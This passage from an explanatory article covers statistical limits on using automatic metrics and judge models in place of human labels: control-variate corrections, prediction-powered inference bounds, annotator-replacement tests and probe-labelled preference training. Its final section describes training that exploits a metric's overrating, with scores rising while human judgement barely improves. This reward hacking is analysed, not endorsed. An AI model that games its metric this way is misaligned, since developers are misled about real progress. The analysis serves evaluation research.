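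The noise term can be negative because random error in the human ranking sometimes makes a wrong metric look right. Bias accounts for nearly all of the disagreement, so running the metric on more outputs would barely reduce it. Bias also makes the translation result hard to generalize. On summaries, ROUGE's bias put 29% of pairs in the wrong order, while three experts rating 100 summaries per system got fewer than 5% wrong.

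Telling similar systems apart takes many human judgements. Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a 1-point difference between translation systems takes at least 10,000 judgements, even with idealized raters, and the top five Chinese-English systems at WMT 2019 were within 3 points of each other. Differences in BERTScore were statistically significant for over half of the system pairs where differences in human scores were not. But significance only means that a larger test set would probably give the same result, which can still be wrong if the metric is biased.

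The analysis treats the average crowd worker's score as the truth. Professional linguists sometimes rank systems differently, so a developer who cares about the linguists' opinion would have to count the crowd workers' scores as biased too.

### Correcting the metric's average

A developer can also combine the two. People judge a random sample of n outputs, and the metric scores those outputs and N others. The corrected estimate of the system's average human score is:

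corrected average = m̄(N) + [ h̄(n) − m̄(n) ]

Here m̄(N) is the metric's average over the N other outputs, and h̄(n) and m̄(n) are the human and metric averages over the sample. Suppose raters accept 70 of 100 answers, and the metric averages 0.78 on those answers and 0.80 on 10,000 others. The estimate is 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.78) = 0.72. It is higher than 0.70 because, judging by the metric, the 100 answers were slightly worse than usual.

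The estimate is unbiased however bad the metric is, because the metric's average error appears in both of its scores and cancels out. A bad metric can still make the estimate noisier, so it helps to give the metric a weight λ:

estimate = h̄(n) + λ [ m̄(N) − m̄(n) ]

With λ = 0 this is the human average alone, and with λ = 1 it is the correction above. If the metric can score an unlimited number of outputs, m̄(N) has no variance, and the variance of the estimate is

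( σₕ² − 2λρσₕσₘ + λ²σₘ² ) / n

where σₕ and σₘ are the standard deviations of the human and metric scores and ρ is the correlation between them across outputs. This is smallest when λ = ρσₕ/σₘ. Putting that value back in gives

σₕ² (1 − ρ²) / n

The average of n human labels, each with variance σₕ², has variance σₕ²/n. Combining the labels with the metric multiplies this variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the human labels. So n labels with the metric give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) labels without it.

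| Correlation between metric and human scores | Value of 100 human labels |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.71 | about 200 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The weight λ matters most for mediocre metrics. If human and metric scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the correction with λ = 1 has the same variance as the human average, so it saves no labels. The benefit is also smaller when there are few unlabelled outputs. At the same correlation, 100 labelled outputs and 100 unlabelled ones give an estimate as precise as 114 labels alone would, compared with 133 if the supply of unlabelled outputs were unlimited.

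### Small savings in practice

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, tested this correction, which statisticians call a control variate. They collected 10,000 human judgements of summaries and of answers to questions, and combined them with BLEU, ROUGE and similar metrics. The metrics reduced the number of human judgements needed by only 7% to 13%.

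One cause was ROUGE's low correlation with human judgement, which was 0.31 for one question-answering system. More than half of all the distinct answers in the study were correct but had a ROUGE score below 0.5.

The other cause was disagreement between annotators. Chaganty and colleagues derive the value of one label as

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

In this formula, ρ is the metric's correlation with the average of many people's judgements, and γ is the variance between annotators judging the same output divided by the variance in quality between outputs. For most of their questions γ was close to 1, and when γ is 1 even a perfect metric only doubles the value of each label. The developer still has to use noisy judgements to estimate how far the metric's scale is from the human one, and no metric can reduce that noise.

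Changing the question put to annotators can lower γ. When annotators corrected a summary instead of rating it, and the researchers measured the amount of editing, γ fell to about a third. But each edited summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating, which cancels out much of the benefit.

Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased estimate has a lower variance in the worst case, so reducing the number of human judgements further would require better metrics or more consistent annotators.

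### The limit for judges no better than the system

Judge models follow human opinion more closely than ROUGE does, and researchers now apply the same correction to them. The correction is part of prediction-powered inference, a 2023 framework that combines a few true labels with many machine predictions. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports that earlier studies using the framework rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than a factor of 1.5, and never by a factor of 2.

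They then proved a limit for the case that matters most to developers of leading models, where the judge is no better than the system it evaluates. Each output has a true score of 1 or 0, such as correct or incorrect, and the judge also gives it a 1 or 0. Let b be the system's average true score and A the share of outputs on which the judge's score matches the true score. If 0.5 ≤ A ≤ b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many outputs it scores.

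The theorem assumes that the developer picks outputs for labelling at random, wants an unbiased estimate, and doesn't model how errors depend on the prompt. Comparing A with b makes the most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

An invented example shows why high agreement isn't enough. A system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and three judges each give the right verdict on 900 of the 1,000 answers.

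| The judge's 100 mistakes | Squared correlation with the truth | Value of 100 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| All reject correct answers | 0.44 | 180 |
| Half reject correct answers, half accept wrong ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| All accept wrong answers | 0 | 100 |

The judge in the last row accepts everything, so its verdicts contain no information. It agrees with the truth 90% of the time only because the system is right 90% of the time. The same problem affects safety tests. If 99% of a model's answers are safe, a judge that calls every answer safe is 99% accurate and finds none of the unsafe ones.

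Uncorrected verdicts are even riskier. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can raise or lower a system's score by up to 10 points, and that this bias can differ between systems. Without further assumptions, such a judge reliably ranks only systems that are more than 20 points apart.

In their experiments, the factor stayed below two for judges on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it exceeded two only when the judges evaluated a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor slightly, but it stayed below two for the strongest systems.

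The limit does not apply to tasks where checking is much easier than solving. Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit for a judge that makes a fraction ε of the system's mistakes: it can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could therefore multiply it by up to four.

Knowing something about the judge's errors in advance could also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adjusts the estimate for how often the judge accepts good and bad answers. If a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and accepts 80% overall, the true share of good answers is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or about 83%. Reliable limits on these rates add information that Dorner's theorem does not include, but limits that are wrong for the new system would bias the result.

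### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Corrections leave human labels in the estimate. A researcher who wants to use a model's labels alone needs a different kind of evidence, and a percentage such as 70% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result:

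1. At least three people and the model label the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are often enough.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, check whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well, and the share on which the person did.
4. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance ε.
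5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the cost of people's time. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Under the expert allowance, a model that does at least as well on 70% of items can beat an expert who does so on 85%, given enough items. A model that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but not necessarily as good as a person.

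On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed when the researchers tried several ways of prompting. With plain prompts, none passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to ordinary preference labelling. GPT-4o still matched the expert majority on 68% of items there, while the experts matched each other on 66%.

Passing the test justifies using the model instead of recruiting another annotator from the same group for the same kind of item. It doesn't show that the labels are correct, and it means little if the annotators were careless, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed. It also doesn't justify having a model make every label in a training run, where there are no other annotators to outvote its mistakes as there are in a panel.

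The test needs the same people to label many of the same items, which rarely happens on sites like Chatbot Arena. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks that disagreement among the three rises by no more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with each model's best prompting method. On one image dataset with known correct answers, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

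Preference labels are a difficult case for this test. In most of the datasets of preferences between generated outputs, agreement between people was below 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, because replacing one nearly random label with another changes very little. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

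### From a few labels to many training pairs

Correcting the metric's average doesn't help build preference pairs, because the correction adds the same amount to every output's score and leaves their order unchanged. To use a few labels in training, a developer has to learn from them which individual outputs people prefer.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, do this with a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. They run the model on 500 labelled pairs and record the activations at the end of each answer, from layers near the middle of the model. A small classifier called a linear probe then learns to tell chosen answers from rejected ones:

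f(a) = σ( w · a + c )

Here a is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant c. The probe scores both answers in each of 50,000 unlabelled pairs and marks the higher-scoring one as chosen. DPO or a similar method then trains the model on these pairs.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, the probes matched 58% to 62% of the labels. That is low, but human annotators agreed with each other on only about 63% of the dataset. The models did no better than chance when prompted to label the same pairs.

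Labelling extra pairs with a probe helped somewhat. Galatolo and Beloucif compared DPO on 50,000 probe-labelled pairs with DPO on just the 500 human-labelled ones, using a judge model to evaluate the results. The probe-labelled version won more often for four of five models, but two of those leads were small (38.0% to 37.6%, and 33.8% to 30.4%). Training directly on human labels generally caught up with 1,000 to 2,500 labels, and was clearly better with all 50,000 original labels.

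Probe labels seemed to work much better with IPO, a variant of DPO. Models trained on them often beat models trained with IPO on all the original labels. But in a control on two other datasets, for all five models, the judge preferred the version trained on random labels to the one trained on probe labels. If random labels do better than both, beating the original labels is weak evidence that the probe's labels are good.

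Four annotators checked a small part of the results, comparing 250 pairs of answers across six match-ups, or about 40 per match-up.

| Model and method | Opponent | People preferred the probe-labelled model | Tie | People preferred the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | Original labels | 21.7% | 17.4% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | Random labels | 42.0% | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | Original labels | 20.9% | 14.0% | 65.1% |
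| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | Random labels | 28.1% | 43.8% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | Original labels | 76.2% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | Random labels | 52.6% | 21.1% | 26.3% |

Galatolo and Beloucif write that people and the judge model agreed on the direction of all six results. Their main table contradicts this for IPO, where the judge preferred the model trained on original labels by 45% to 34% and the one trained on random labels by 54% to 28%. With so few human comparisons, it is unclear which to believe. The DPO results are more consistent and support the modest conclusion that, with a probe, 500 labels can be as useful as perhaps 1,000 or 2,000, but not 50,000.

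Some of the loss comes from DPO's sensitivity to wrong labels. Label smoothing, which trains the model on the assumption that some labels are wrong, reduced the smallest model's losses against original labels from 63% to 33%, with most of the difference becoming ties.

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses human-labelled pairs to label single, unpaired answers. An answer's reward is the average log-probability the model gives its tokens. The method finds the reward threshold that best separates chosen from rejected answers in the labelled pairs, then treats unlabelled answers above it as good and those below it as bad. Training starts with the human labels and gradually gives more weight to the labels set by the threshold. A Mistral model trained this way on 1% of a standard preference dataset plus unlabelled answers beat models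 trained with other methods on 10% of the dataset.

Lee and colleagues warn of feedback loops when models label training data. Their own method also carries this risk, although the human labels provide some protection. No method of this kind adds human judgement beyond the labels it starts with. If the 500 labelled pairs contain no example of a particular fault, the program has to predict how people would judge it, and it may repeat the same wrong prediction thousands of times.

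### Why a correction goes out of date

A correction works only for outputs like the ones people judged. Call the average human score minus the average metric score B. If a developer measures B on the old model and applies it to the trained one, the estimate is wrong by

B(old) − B(new)

Training on the metric tends to make this error positive, because it rewards any output that the metric overrates. In the earlier example, the metric's average was 0.80 and the correction was −0.08, which gave an estimate of 0.72. Suppose training raises the metric's average to 0.92. The old correction then gives an estimate of 0.84, an improvement of 12 points. If people would accept only 75% of the new answers, the real improvement is 3 points and the correction should have been −0.17.

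According to Chaganty and colleagues, developers in a summarization competition in the 2000s tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human summaries, while human ratings hardly improved. Evaluators who corrected ROUGE using human judgements of the earlier systems would have counted nearly all of the increase in ROUGE as real progress.

The metric's correlation with human judgement can also change. Chaganty and colleagues found that word-overlap metrics followed human judgement more closely for systems that copied phrases from the source than for systems that wrote their own. Training can also push nearly all outputs to a high metric score, which leaves little variation in the scores to correlate with human judgement. The best weight λ then changes, and using the old one can make the estimate noisier than one from human labels alone.

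The remedy is to label a new random sample from each version of the model. In the example, 100 fresh labels would measure the 75% acceptance rate with a standard error of about 4 points, just enough to suggest that the estimate of 84% is too high. These labels would correct the reported score, but not any behaviour the model had learned from the metric.
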